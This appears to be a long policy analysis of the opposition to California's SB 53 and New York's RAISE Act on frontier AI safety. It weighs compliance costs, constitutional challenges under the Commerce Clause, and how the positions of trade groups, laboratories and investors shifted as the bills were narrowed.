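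The bill partly addressed this concern. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, harm inflicted by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety measures. The Alliance was therefore wrong to say that developers would be liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent". But a court might have decided that keeping the weights private was a reasonable security measure, in which case publishing them could itself have been the fault.

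"De facto ban" is too strong, because a developer could still have released an open model that posed no unreasonable risk. But the standard was uncertain, and a first violation could have cost $10 million. Even specialists described the standard differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "Strict Liability", which normally means liability without fault, although the word "unreasonable" suggests a test of fault. Hochul accepted part of the complaint. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

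The rewrite removed both the ban and the duty to prevent unreasonable risk. Like SB 53, RAISE as signed requires the same documents whether or not a developer publishes its model's weights. A developer would save very little on compliance by keeping the weights private, so the Alliance's main objection does not apply to either law in force.

The Alliance also objected to the compute threshold, arguing that small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones. Its campaign page, *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, adds that the bill would leave out smaller foreign developers. If so, the law may miss some dangerous models, which is a reason to doubt its value. This doesn't show that the law is expensive, though, because a fixed compute threshold covers fewer models as training becomes more efficient.

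### Which companies RAISE would have covered

The American Innovators Network (AIN), a lobbying coalition of startups and venture firms backed by Andreessen Horowitz, made much broader claims. On *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page that asked New Yorkers to demand a veto, AIN warned that RAISE would "crush small startups" and hand much of the market to entrenched companies. It dismissed the bill's $100 million threshold, saying the total covered a company's entire life and all the research behind its models, "so every startup will eventually be covered".

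The bill's text does not support this. "Compute cost" meant only the cost of a model's final training run, at average cloud prices, so research and failed experiments did not count. The total did run over a company's whole life, but it included only spending on frontier models. A model trained from scratch counted as a frontier model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. A startup that trained a hundred models from scratch at $25 million each would have had a total of zero. Cheaper training would have taken models out of the bill's scope by bringing their cost below $100 million, whereas AIN expected more startups to reach the threshold as training became more efficient.

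AIN's concern was better founded for distilled models, which counted as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million. Perault had worried in the interview that many $25 million models could add up to $100 million. A startup that made five distilled models at that price would have spent $125 million and become a large developer. The AI Alliance's campaign page said that the bill would regulate anyone who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model, but a company had no duties until its total spending passed $100 million.

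AIN also warned of "external review". An earlier draft of RAISE had included outside audits, but the version that passed did not require external review. It did require developers to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat their tests.

The claim that RAISE would entrench big companies had some merit when the bill had no revenue threshold. In the signed version, most duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, so those duties cost the largest companies more than their smaller rivals.

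### What compliance costs

Many of the duties are not new to the laboratories that the laws mainly target. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough. In a letter of support reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with approaches similar to its own. AIN made the same point against RAISE, complaining that it "duplicates existing safeguards". If a company already has those safeguards, it has already paid for much of the work. The additional cost comes from duties such as reporting incidents to the state, sending it summaries about internal use, running an anonymous channel for employees, and explaining every redaction in a published document.

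RAISE's sponsors also cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed. *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), a joint statement with Bores, said this proved that the claim that such duties were impossible "was always a lie". The signatures suggest that large companies can manage such work, but they don't show how much it costs or whether a startup could afford it.

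In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked leading AI chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart describes the first-year figure as roughly one full-time employee. The bill he describes had third-party audits and penalties of 5% and 15% of compute cost. RAISE as passed had neither, so the estimates probably overstate the hours needed under that version, and overstate them even more for the law as signed.

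The method is also weak. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart had applied it to a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department quarterly. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart infers from this and two similar comparisons that officials tend to underestimate such costs, and trade associations had told the department the same. But he compares estimates with other estimates, not with any company's actual spending, and he calls them all "heroic". Andreessen Horowitz has itself complained about the lack of evidence. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) says judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits.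 That lack of data also makes it hard to support the firm's claim that disclosure is extraordinarily expensive.

Even the highest of these figures is small for a company that has to bear the full set of duties. Consider a frontier developer with revenue just over $500 million:

- **Staff time.** California's economists used a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers in a study that Rinehart cites. At that rate, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000, or 0.06% of the company's revenue. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate in his article, they cost $1.1 million, or 0.22%.
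- **Penalties.** SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6%. Under RAISE as passed, the maximums of $10 million and $30 million would have been 2% and 6%.

A developer that complies with one state's law needs little extra staff time to comply with the other, because the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York also requires large developers to help fund a new state office, but the amendment published by the New York State Senate sets no cap on what they pay, so the size of the charge is unknown. Privately held developers must also tell the office who owns at least 5% of the company, which could include venture investors.

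A startup whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold, has no duties as a frontier developer under either law, regardless of its revenue. One that crosses the threshold with $50 million in revenue has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, and neither attorney general can fine it for errors in its short report.

### Indirect costs

Opponents can reply that a startup may have to spend money to find out whether a law applies to it. SB 53 counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the total compute. A startup that fine-tunes a large open model might fear that the original developer's training counts against it. The statute's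 wording suggests otherwise, since it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The startup would still have to pay a lawyer to settle the question, though this probably wouldn't take long.

The revenue test could also cover small laboratories, because it includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation therefore counts as large. A laboratory controlled by an investor that also controls other companies could count as large too, though venture firms usually hold minority stakes.

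Startups also have some reason to expect the thresholds to change. The legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Even without a new law, more companies will pass the $500 million threshold as they grow, because the statute fixes it in dollars. By then, however, they should be able to pay for compliance. Perault said in the interview that once a company takes in hundreds of millions of dollars, it can devote a percentage to it.

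## The view that opponents object to states writing the rules

Andreessen Horowitz says that AI should have rules and that the Constitution largely settles who writes them. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market, including how models are built, while states should police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination.

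Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, argued in a16z's recorded conversation *Who Regulates AI?* that a company cannot train one version of a model to Kentucky's standards and another to California's, because training takes months and is very expensive. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who largely agrees with the firm, compared state rules on training to letting California redesign the engine of every American car. He said California may set its own speed limits because they don't change the engine. He also objected that people in other states would have to live with California's choices without being able to vote there.

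These are good arguments against a state training standard, but SB 53 doesn't set one, and a company can use a single published framework for every state. In terms of Frazier's comparison, it is as if California had told carmakers to publish how they test their engines and then run those tests. The law does affect development, since a company must follow its framework wherever it trains its models, but the company writes that framework itself. Frazier himself hesitated over SB 53, including it among the more onerous state laws only "depending on who you ask".

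### The dormant Commerce Clause

The firm also makes a legal argument based on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. Under this limit, states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. A state law can violate it by discriminating against other states, by burdening interstate trade far more than it helps local people, or, in some cases, by controlling what happens outside the state.

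Discrimination is the easiest to assess. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gives the example of New Jersey, which closed its landfills to other states' garbage. SB 53, by contrast, applies its publication and reporting duties to every frontier developer on the same terms, and several of the biggest, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California. Ramaswamy and Perault accept that states rarely design AI laws to treat outsiders worse. The conservative Daily Signal's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* also concedes this.

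That leaves the firm without the most reliable ground for a challenge. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, said the core of the doctrine "requires discrimination by one state against other states", according to Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025).

### Weighing benefits against burdens

A law that treats everyone alike can still be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement on how growers packed cantaloupes. Arizona had little at stake beyond the reputation of its growers, and the rule was expensive to obey. Mezzina's example is an Iowa ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in neighboring states. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their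 loads to smaller vehicles, and the Court did not believe Iowa's claim that the ban made its roads safer.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* made the test harder to use in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, including pigs raised in other states. Producers said that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2%, or at least $290 million, but the Court upheld the law. Three justices wanted to abandon the balancing test, but the other six kept it.

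The justices also disagreed about whether the burden was heavy enough to matter. Four thought it was not, because producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. The four dissenters would have let the producers' case go forward. Perault and Ramaswamy write that the dissenters would have invalidated the law. That overstates the dissenters' position, because the producers would still have had to prove their claims.

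*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo that the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote for the American Innovators Network, advises that challengers to state AI laws such as SB 53 now need "something more than mere compliance costs". Their best case would be against a law that a company cannot avoid by leaving the state or running a separate operation for it, or one whose costs it cannot pass on to customers.

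SB 53 has some of these features. Its definitions are not limited to models built or offered in California, so on a literal reading a company could leave the state and still have duties. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep them out of California in any case. Nor can a company easily confine its safety framework to one state, because the framework describes how it manages its models everywhere. Perault and Ramaswamy add that leading chatbots have free versions, which leaves "no price to raise". (Their developers do also sell paid ones.)

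But the burden is small. Even at Rinehart's highest figures, staff time costs a large developer no more than about 0.22% of its revenue. Reporting incidents costs almost nothing unless something goes badly wrong. Even if developers cannot avoid the burden, a challenger would still have to show that the cost of writing and publishing these documents clearly outweighs any benefit to Californians from knowing how developers manage catastrophic risk.

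William Jay, another lawyer on the firm's panel, conceded that filing disclosures "may not seem like a very large burden". He objected instead to laws that forbid a company to release a model anywhere until it has filed its paperwork with the state, which he called "the camel's nose into the tent". SB 53 comes close to this, since a developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new model, and the text does not limit this to releases in California. But the developer posts the report on its own website and doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model.

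### The firm's two papers

Perault and Ramaswamy's September 2025 paper criticizes Colorado's AI law, New York's RAISE Act as passed, and California's AB 1018, which would have required developers to test for discriminatory effects and undergo outside audits. It does not discuss SB 53. Its best example is a developer in Washington State that could not release an open model because of what someone else might do with it in New York. That would have seriously burdened interstate commerce, but it depended on RAISE's ban on release, which the rewrite removed.

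The paper is weaker on benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy write that neither bill contains "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use", yet they quote RAISE's requirement to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk. They also suggest that safety rules could make AI less safe by drawing a small developer's attention from routine problems to unlikely catastrophes. This is possible, but not much of a worry under SB 53, which requires only large developers to publish risk assessments.

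In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, calls the whole argument "legally meritless" as applied to the main state laws on frontier AI. He says that whether a safety law will make people safer is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature disagreed with Andreessen Horowitz about it. Courts usually leave such judgments to legislatures, and the Court in *Pike* noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. Bullock also complains that people who make this argument often ignore *Ross* or cite only its dissents. That criticism is unfair to Perault and Ramaswamy, who describe the majority's reasoning at some length, but Bullock has the better case about how courts are likely to rule.

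The firm's second paper, published in April 2026, is more modest. xAI had just sued over Colorado's AI law, which put the argument before a court. Ramaswamy and Perault complain that data on costs and benefits is lacking, and that the Supreme Court has never said how far costs must exceed benefits to be "clearly excessive". They ask whether $3 of cost for every $1 of benefit would qualify if $2 does not.

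Ramaswamy and Perault propose that every state AI bill come with an estimate of its costs, evidence of its benefits and a list of the cheaper options that legislators rejected. Officials would review each law every six to twelve months, and companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. These proposals are sensible, and they admit that better evidence would save some laws and defeat others. For now, the lack of evidence mostly helps the states, because whoever challenges a law has to show that its burden is excessive. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) will supply a little of the missing evidence. From 2027, it requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The law does not provide for measuring compliance costs.

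### Effects outside the state

The remaining objection is that California is regulating what companies do elsewhere. Courts once said broadly that a state could not control commerce wholly outside its borders. *Ross* greatly narrowed this rule. A law is no longer invalid merely because it has practical effects in other states, although a state still may not tie its prices to prices elsewhere. In 2025 a federal appeals court also struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the price of drugs sold outside the state.

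The law is unclear between these cases. In *Ross*, California regulated the sale of pork within the state. Mezzina imagines that it had instead made it illegal for an Iowa farmer to raise pigs inhumanely if the pork later reached California. The practical effect might be much the same, but California would then be regulating the farm directly, which he thinks still raises serious questions.

SB 53 looks more like Mezzina's variation than the actual pork law, because it imposes duties on the developer rather than regulating sales in California. Suppose a company in Seattle loses control of a frontier model in a Texas data center and someone in Texas is hurt. Read literally, SB 53 requires the company to report this to California within 15 days. California could defend the requirement by saying that the same model serves Californians, who might be hurt next. That defense would be much weaker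 if the company did not offer the model in California.

This is the firm's best constitutional argument against SB 53, but it would not help opponents much. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer on the panel, pointed out that courts may read a law with no stated geographic limit as applying only within the state, to avoid this problem. SB 53 also provides that if a court finds one application of the law invalid, the rest stands. A Seattle company might therefore win an exemption for some of its conduct while OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco, remained fully covered. Arnold & Porter advised the American Innovators Network that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. If so, the firm's distinction between use and development has no basis in the Constitution, and California may regulate the large amount of AI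 development that takes place there.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the journal's blog, answers the objection differently, arguing that differences between state laws are not a constitutional injury in themselves. Courts used to worry that one state's law would govern the whole internet because a website could not tell where its users were, but companies can now detect users' locations and adjust their products. The argument is convincing for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. But detecting location does not help a developer that has published its model's weights, and a company-wide safety framework cannot vary with the user's location. SB 53 gives a company little reason to vary anything by state, however, since a document written for California does no harm to readers in other states.

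Some allies of the firm have begun looking for another theory. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, concedes that *Ross* makes the dormant Commerce Clause a less compelling basis for such challenges. He proposes that courts strike down state laws that close off national markets, hinder federal projects or break up a subject that needs one national rule. He bases the last category on *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's limit on the length of trains. Railroads had to take long trains apart before crossing Arizona and reassemble them on the other side. SB 53 requires nothing comparable, so it might well survive Frazier's doctrine too.

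### Patchwork and harmonization

Opponents also complain that companies will face a patchwork of conflicting state laws, a practical objection that does not depend on the laws being unconstitutional. The day after Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network said in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that it shared the law's aim of transparency but feared "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes". The worry extends beyond accelerationists and Republicans. a16z's *Preemption, Explained* quotes the Biden administration's Justice Department, which warned that rules like California's on pork could make a whole industry conform to whichever large state was "the greatest outlier".

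The main reply to this objection is that New York adopted California's terms. Phillips-Robins and Singer conclude from this that the feared flood of conflicting laws has not arrived for frontier AI. A Utah bill also overlaps with SB 53. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's similar law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and leaves the public to judge them.

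The remaining differences add to a company's work, but it can comply with both laws. A developer that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. The patchwork argument is mostly wrong about the two laws in force or about to take effect. It could become stronger if New York's new office writes many rules of its own, or if officials in different states interpret the same wording differently.

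SB 53 also makes some room for federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard for companies to follow instead of California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard need not report to California unless that standard requires it, but breaking the standard also breaks California law. OpenAI praised the law for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in Tech Policy Press. The path is narrower than that suggests, because it covers only incident reports, not the published framework or the transparency reports, and the office may decline to designate a standard.

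There was also no equivalent federal law for a company to follow. The Governor of California (2025) said that SB 53 "fills this gap" and offers the nation a model. Frazier reads statements like this as admitting that a state is trying to do Congress's job. Perault and Ramaswamy likewise argue, correctly, that Congress's inaction gives states no additional power. But states already have broad power to protect their residents, and they don't lose it because their officials hope others will copy them.

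### Sincere and convenient objections

An opponent who objects only to states writing the rules would support a federal law that made the same companies publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, and that penalized those that did not. Supporting "a federal standard" in general is not enough to show that this is the objection, because the standard might require nothing. When Newsom signed SB 53, McCune called for the federal government "to lead in governing the national AI market" but did not say what it should require of developers.

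Congress can displace state laws without replacing them. In *Preemption, Explained*, Perault asked whether Congress must pass its own transparency law to override state ones, and Kedem answered, "Not necessarily." An opponent who wants the duties to survive therefore has to ask Congress to include them in federal law. Perault has said that the firm supported the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on some state AI laws, which critics attacked for offering no federal rules in their place. That support is evidence against the claim that the firm objects only to who writes the rules, though a later proposal from the firm could outweigh it.

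Failing the test would not prove dishonesty, because a person can sincerely believe that Congress should decide and that it should do very little. Frazier openly acknowledges that if a court strikes down a state law under his doctrine and Congress has no power to act, "the result is no rule at all", and he writes that the Constitution tolerates that. The objection becomes one of convenience when someone tells a state legislature that the only problem is who writes the rule and then fights the same rule in Washington.

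Andreessen Horowitz was already promoting its fact sheet for AI models five months before the first of its papers on the Commerce Clause. If the firm would accept that disclosure requirement from a state, it does not object to every state rule for developers.

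## Whether opposition in California fell as SB 53 was narrowed

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from February 2024, when Wiener unveiled it, but startups and investors became vocal only around June, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 organizations as opposed and two more as opposed unless amended. None of the 21 was an AI laboratory or venture firm, and some, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, had little obvious interest in frontier models.

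The investors then campaigned publicly. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes Andreessen Horowitz's website, stopsb1047.com, which gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, organized a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill had at one stage involved the penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying under oath, not failing to foresee someone else's crime. NVCA (2024), the national venture capital association, wrote to the legislature that the bill could stifle innovation and undermine American leadership in AI.

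Meta and Google also opposed SB 1047. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted that it would make the state one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). When the bill went to Newsom, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it. Anthropic, by contrast, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" after Wiener accepted several of the company's amendments.

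More than 150 organizations and individuals eventually opposed SB 1047, over three times as many as supported it, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, also pointed to letters from researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. Andreessen Horowitz attracted most of the attention, which may exaggerate its importance. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, calls the firm's campaign dishonest but describes the firm as one of several major players, and perhaps not the most politically influential.

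### What the opponents said in 2024

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the broadest case against the bill. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), they called SB 1047 "fundamentally flawed" and wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. They had several reasons:

- The bill regulated the technology itself, when the country needed a national approach.
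- It made developers answer for what other people did with their models, which would stop companies from publishing the weights of large ones.
- It required data centers to collect information about customers who might be training a large model, and to be able to shut them down.
- It judged models by computing power and cost, so it would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train.

The liability argument was the most serious, but the coalition overstated it by comparing the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. The bill required "reasonable care," which is not a guarantee, and the coalition criticized that standard as vague in the same document.

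Two of these four objections could also apply to SB 53, because it is a state law about how companies develop models and it uses a compute threshold. The other two do not apply, because SB 53 does not contain the duties that provoked them. If the coalition had sincerely objected to regulating the technology itself, it should have considered SB 53 unfixable too.

### What legislators cut from SB 53

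SB 53 was already lighter than SB 1047 in July 2025, when the privacy committee approved it by 10 votes to 0. Legislators then narrowed it again, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that they did so "to address opposition concerns". The main changes were these:

| | Earlier version | Version of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
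| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers contractors | Leaves out contractors |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
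| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Barred |

Some of these changes save companies money. Dropping the audit requirement removes a recurring expense, and the higher revenue threshold exempts mid-sized laboratories from most of the duties. But removing contractors from the whistleblower rules saves almost nothing, and it leaves outside testers, whom companies hire to look for dangerous behavior, without the new protection if they report what they find. Keeping internal risk assessments confidential doesn't save much either, since the company still has to write the summaries. These two changes mainly protect companies from exposure, so "cost" explains everything the opponents won only if it includes embarrassment and legal risk.

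*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), published in the San Francisco Public Press, likewise attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Opponents therefore had less to object to in September partly because their earlier lobbying had already weakened the bill.

### Who was still opposed in September 2025

On 11 September 2025 the privacy committee listed five organizations as opposed to SB 53 and four as opposed unless amended. All nine were also on its list for SB 1047 in June 2024.

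| Organization | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed |
| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Opposed | Opposed |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Opposed | Opposed |
| BSA, a software association | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
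| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Insights Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| 12 other organizations | 11 opposed, one opposed unless amended | Not listed |

Most of the drop from 21 organizations to nine came from outside the technology industry, including associations of manufacturers, advertisers and fuel retailers. Of the seven technology associations on the 2024 list, only the Software and Information Industry Association was missing in 2025. It had published a coalition letter in May 2024 arguing that the federal level was the right place to deal with frontier AI (SIIA (2024)). Two of the technology associations softened their positions, while BSA hardened its own.

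The June 2024 list is a fairer baseline than the Senate's August 2024 tally of 150 opponents because it comes from the same committee as the SB 53 list. The August tally would show a much steeper fall, but it included individuals and came at the end of a long public campaign. The balance still shifted on the committee's lists, which had 39 entries for supporters in June 2024 and 56 for SB 53, although the later list includes one sponsor, Encode, under three names. A separate list from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), verified on 9 September, has the same opponents apart from the Chamber of Progress. The Assembly passed the bill three days later by 45 votes to 7.

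OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator are all missing from the 2025 list. Their absence is weak evidence of consent, because all five were also missing from the June 2024 list and went on to oppose SB 1047. The Assembly judiciary committee's analysis of that bill listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer. Absence is somewhat stronger evidence in September 2025, because the final votes were days away and opponents had almost no time left to stop the bill in the legislature, though they could still have been lobbying the governor.

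A laboratory can also leave lobbying to a trade association. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet in 2024, according to The Nation (2024). But a company's membership doesn't show that it shares the association's position. In 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53 while TechNet was asking for changes to it.

The committee's staff warned that some positions might predate the latest amendments, which may well be true for some of the five organizations in full opposition. The joint letter from the chamber of commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association discusses the text of 5 September, so the warning does not apply to them.

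### What the three associations asked for

In that letter, the three associations thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed their remaining concerns. In the passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they did not call for an end to published safety frameworks.

The associations' first demand was for the law to cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size. This would not have reduced their largest members' costs, and it was the opposite of what Andreessen Horowitz's allies wanted. Vanessa Day, who directs the American Innovators Network, worried about the burden on people building "in small labs and garages" (Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*). Her complaint would have been much more accurate if the law had covered small developers, as the associations wanted.

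The associations next asked for a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it. The request is reasonable, especially for developers of open models, who cannot control what others do with them. It is also modest compared with the chamber's 2024 argument that liability for other people's changes would stop companies from publishing large models.

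They objected to sending the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, and to explaining each redaction in a published document. They feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the summaries, and claimed that the working group had warned against "this level of disclosure". But the passage they quoted is about publishing the details of specific weaknesses. SB 53 requires summaries, which the state must keep confidential. The summaries could still be stolen, depending on how well the Office of Emergency Services protects its files. The developer can also choose a reasonable schedule other than every three months.

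They also opposed the separate whistleblower rules, saying that existing law already protects employees who report illegal or unsafe conduct. They argued that a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk was too subjective a test because researchers often disagree about what is risky. The first objection is weaker because existing law does not cover the same ground. The working group had pointed out that a company can do something dangerous, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law.

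Their last demands concerned enforcement. They wanted penalties only for material failures, more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a penalty. They described the bill as imposing "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", but $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A developer can also amend an incident report when it learns more. A correction period would make much more sense for a missing web link than for a company that had hidden an incident.

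Legislators granted none of these demands, and the Assembly voted on the 5 September text. Still, the chamber had moved from saying a year earlier that no amendment could save SB 1047 to negotiating over redactions and deadlines in SB 53. An opponent would act this way if it mainly objected to the burden of a particular bill.

### The Consumer Technology Association

The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, softened its opposition less. In a letter on 12 August 2025, it asked Newsom to veto SB 53 if the bill reached him in its existing form. It praised him for vetoing SB 1047 and said that "regulation of this breadth" should be a federal matter. Its biggest specific complaint was about outside audits, but it also objected to the timing and scope of transparency reports, the use of cost to measure compute, and the definition of catastrophic risk.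 It cited New York's RAISE Act as another bill that required audits, but the version that had passed did not require them.

Legislators then removed the audits, simplified the reports and revised the definition. The association was still on both lists of opponents in September. It may have had no time to reconsider, or it may have objected more to state rules than to the audits. If the second is true, its opposition to SB 53 fits the view that opponents object to states writing the rules.

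The rest of the letter fits that view less well. The association asked Newsom to veto four other AI bills, including one on automated decisions at work and one on AI in health care. Those bills mostly concerned how people use AI, which Andreessen Horowitz says states may regulate. The association opposed them for reasons such as expense and overlap with existing law. This looks more like general resistance to new state regulation of AI, although opposing four bills doesn't prove that the association would oppose every bill.

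### The laboratories

Anthropic supported both California bills, but SB 53 much more readily. It wrote to the legislature that SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but said that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Many opponents of SB 53 also preferred federal rules, so that preference does not by itself explain their opposition.

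OpenAI's position changed more. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, and its most concrete objection was that the bill was a state law, according to the LessWrong post *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. The post asks whether OpenAI would support the same bill if Congress passed it. It also quotes Max Tegmark, head of the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, asking OpenAI's Jason Kwon how he did want the government to regulate AI.

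In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom arguing that laboratories should only have to comply with federal standards. The interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* calls this "a funny thing to say to a state governor". OpenAI had also suggested European arrangements as an alternative. After Newsom signed SB 53 in September, OpenAI welcomed its provision for federal standards. SB 53 was still a state law, so if OpenAI had objected only to a state writing the rules, it had little reason to sound so much happier. It may have decided that a light state law was tolerable, or that criticizing a law the governor had just signed was pointless.

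It is harder to tell whether opposition from Google and Meta fell. Both had attacked SB 1047 in letters, and neither registered a position on SB 53 with the Assembly committee. SB 53 would have placed a relatively small burden on them. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it turned voluntary commitments on safety testing and protocols that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. But a company that makes such commitments voluntarily may still not want the attorney general to enforce them.

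### The investors

Andreessen Horowitz faced no costs of its own under either SB 1047 or SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Pluribus News reported that Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, warned in a podcast that the bill would set a precedent for other states, with "a huge butterfly effect" on innovation. When Newsom signed SB 53, McCune praised its provisions for startups but still feared that other states would follow.

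The firm's tone had softened, but McCune's complaint about precedent was much the same as Midha's. Midha was talking about a bill with audits, large penalties and a ban on some releases, while McCune was talking about a law with a modest penalty and no audits or release ban.

The American Innovators Network also still objected to regulating models state by state, but it was polite about the law and promised "constructive dialogue" the day after the signing. The headline of Day's article a month later is much angrier than the text. She wrote that the law creates "some AI transparency" and complained mainly that Congress had not set a national standard. She warned that states that act first often delay national solutions, but she gave no example.

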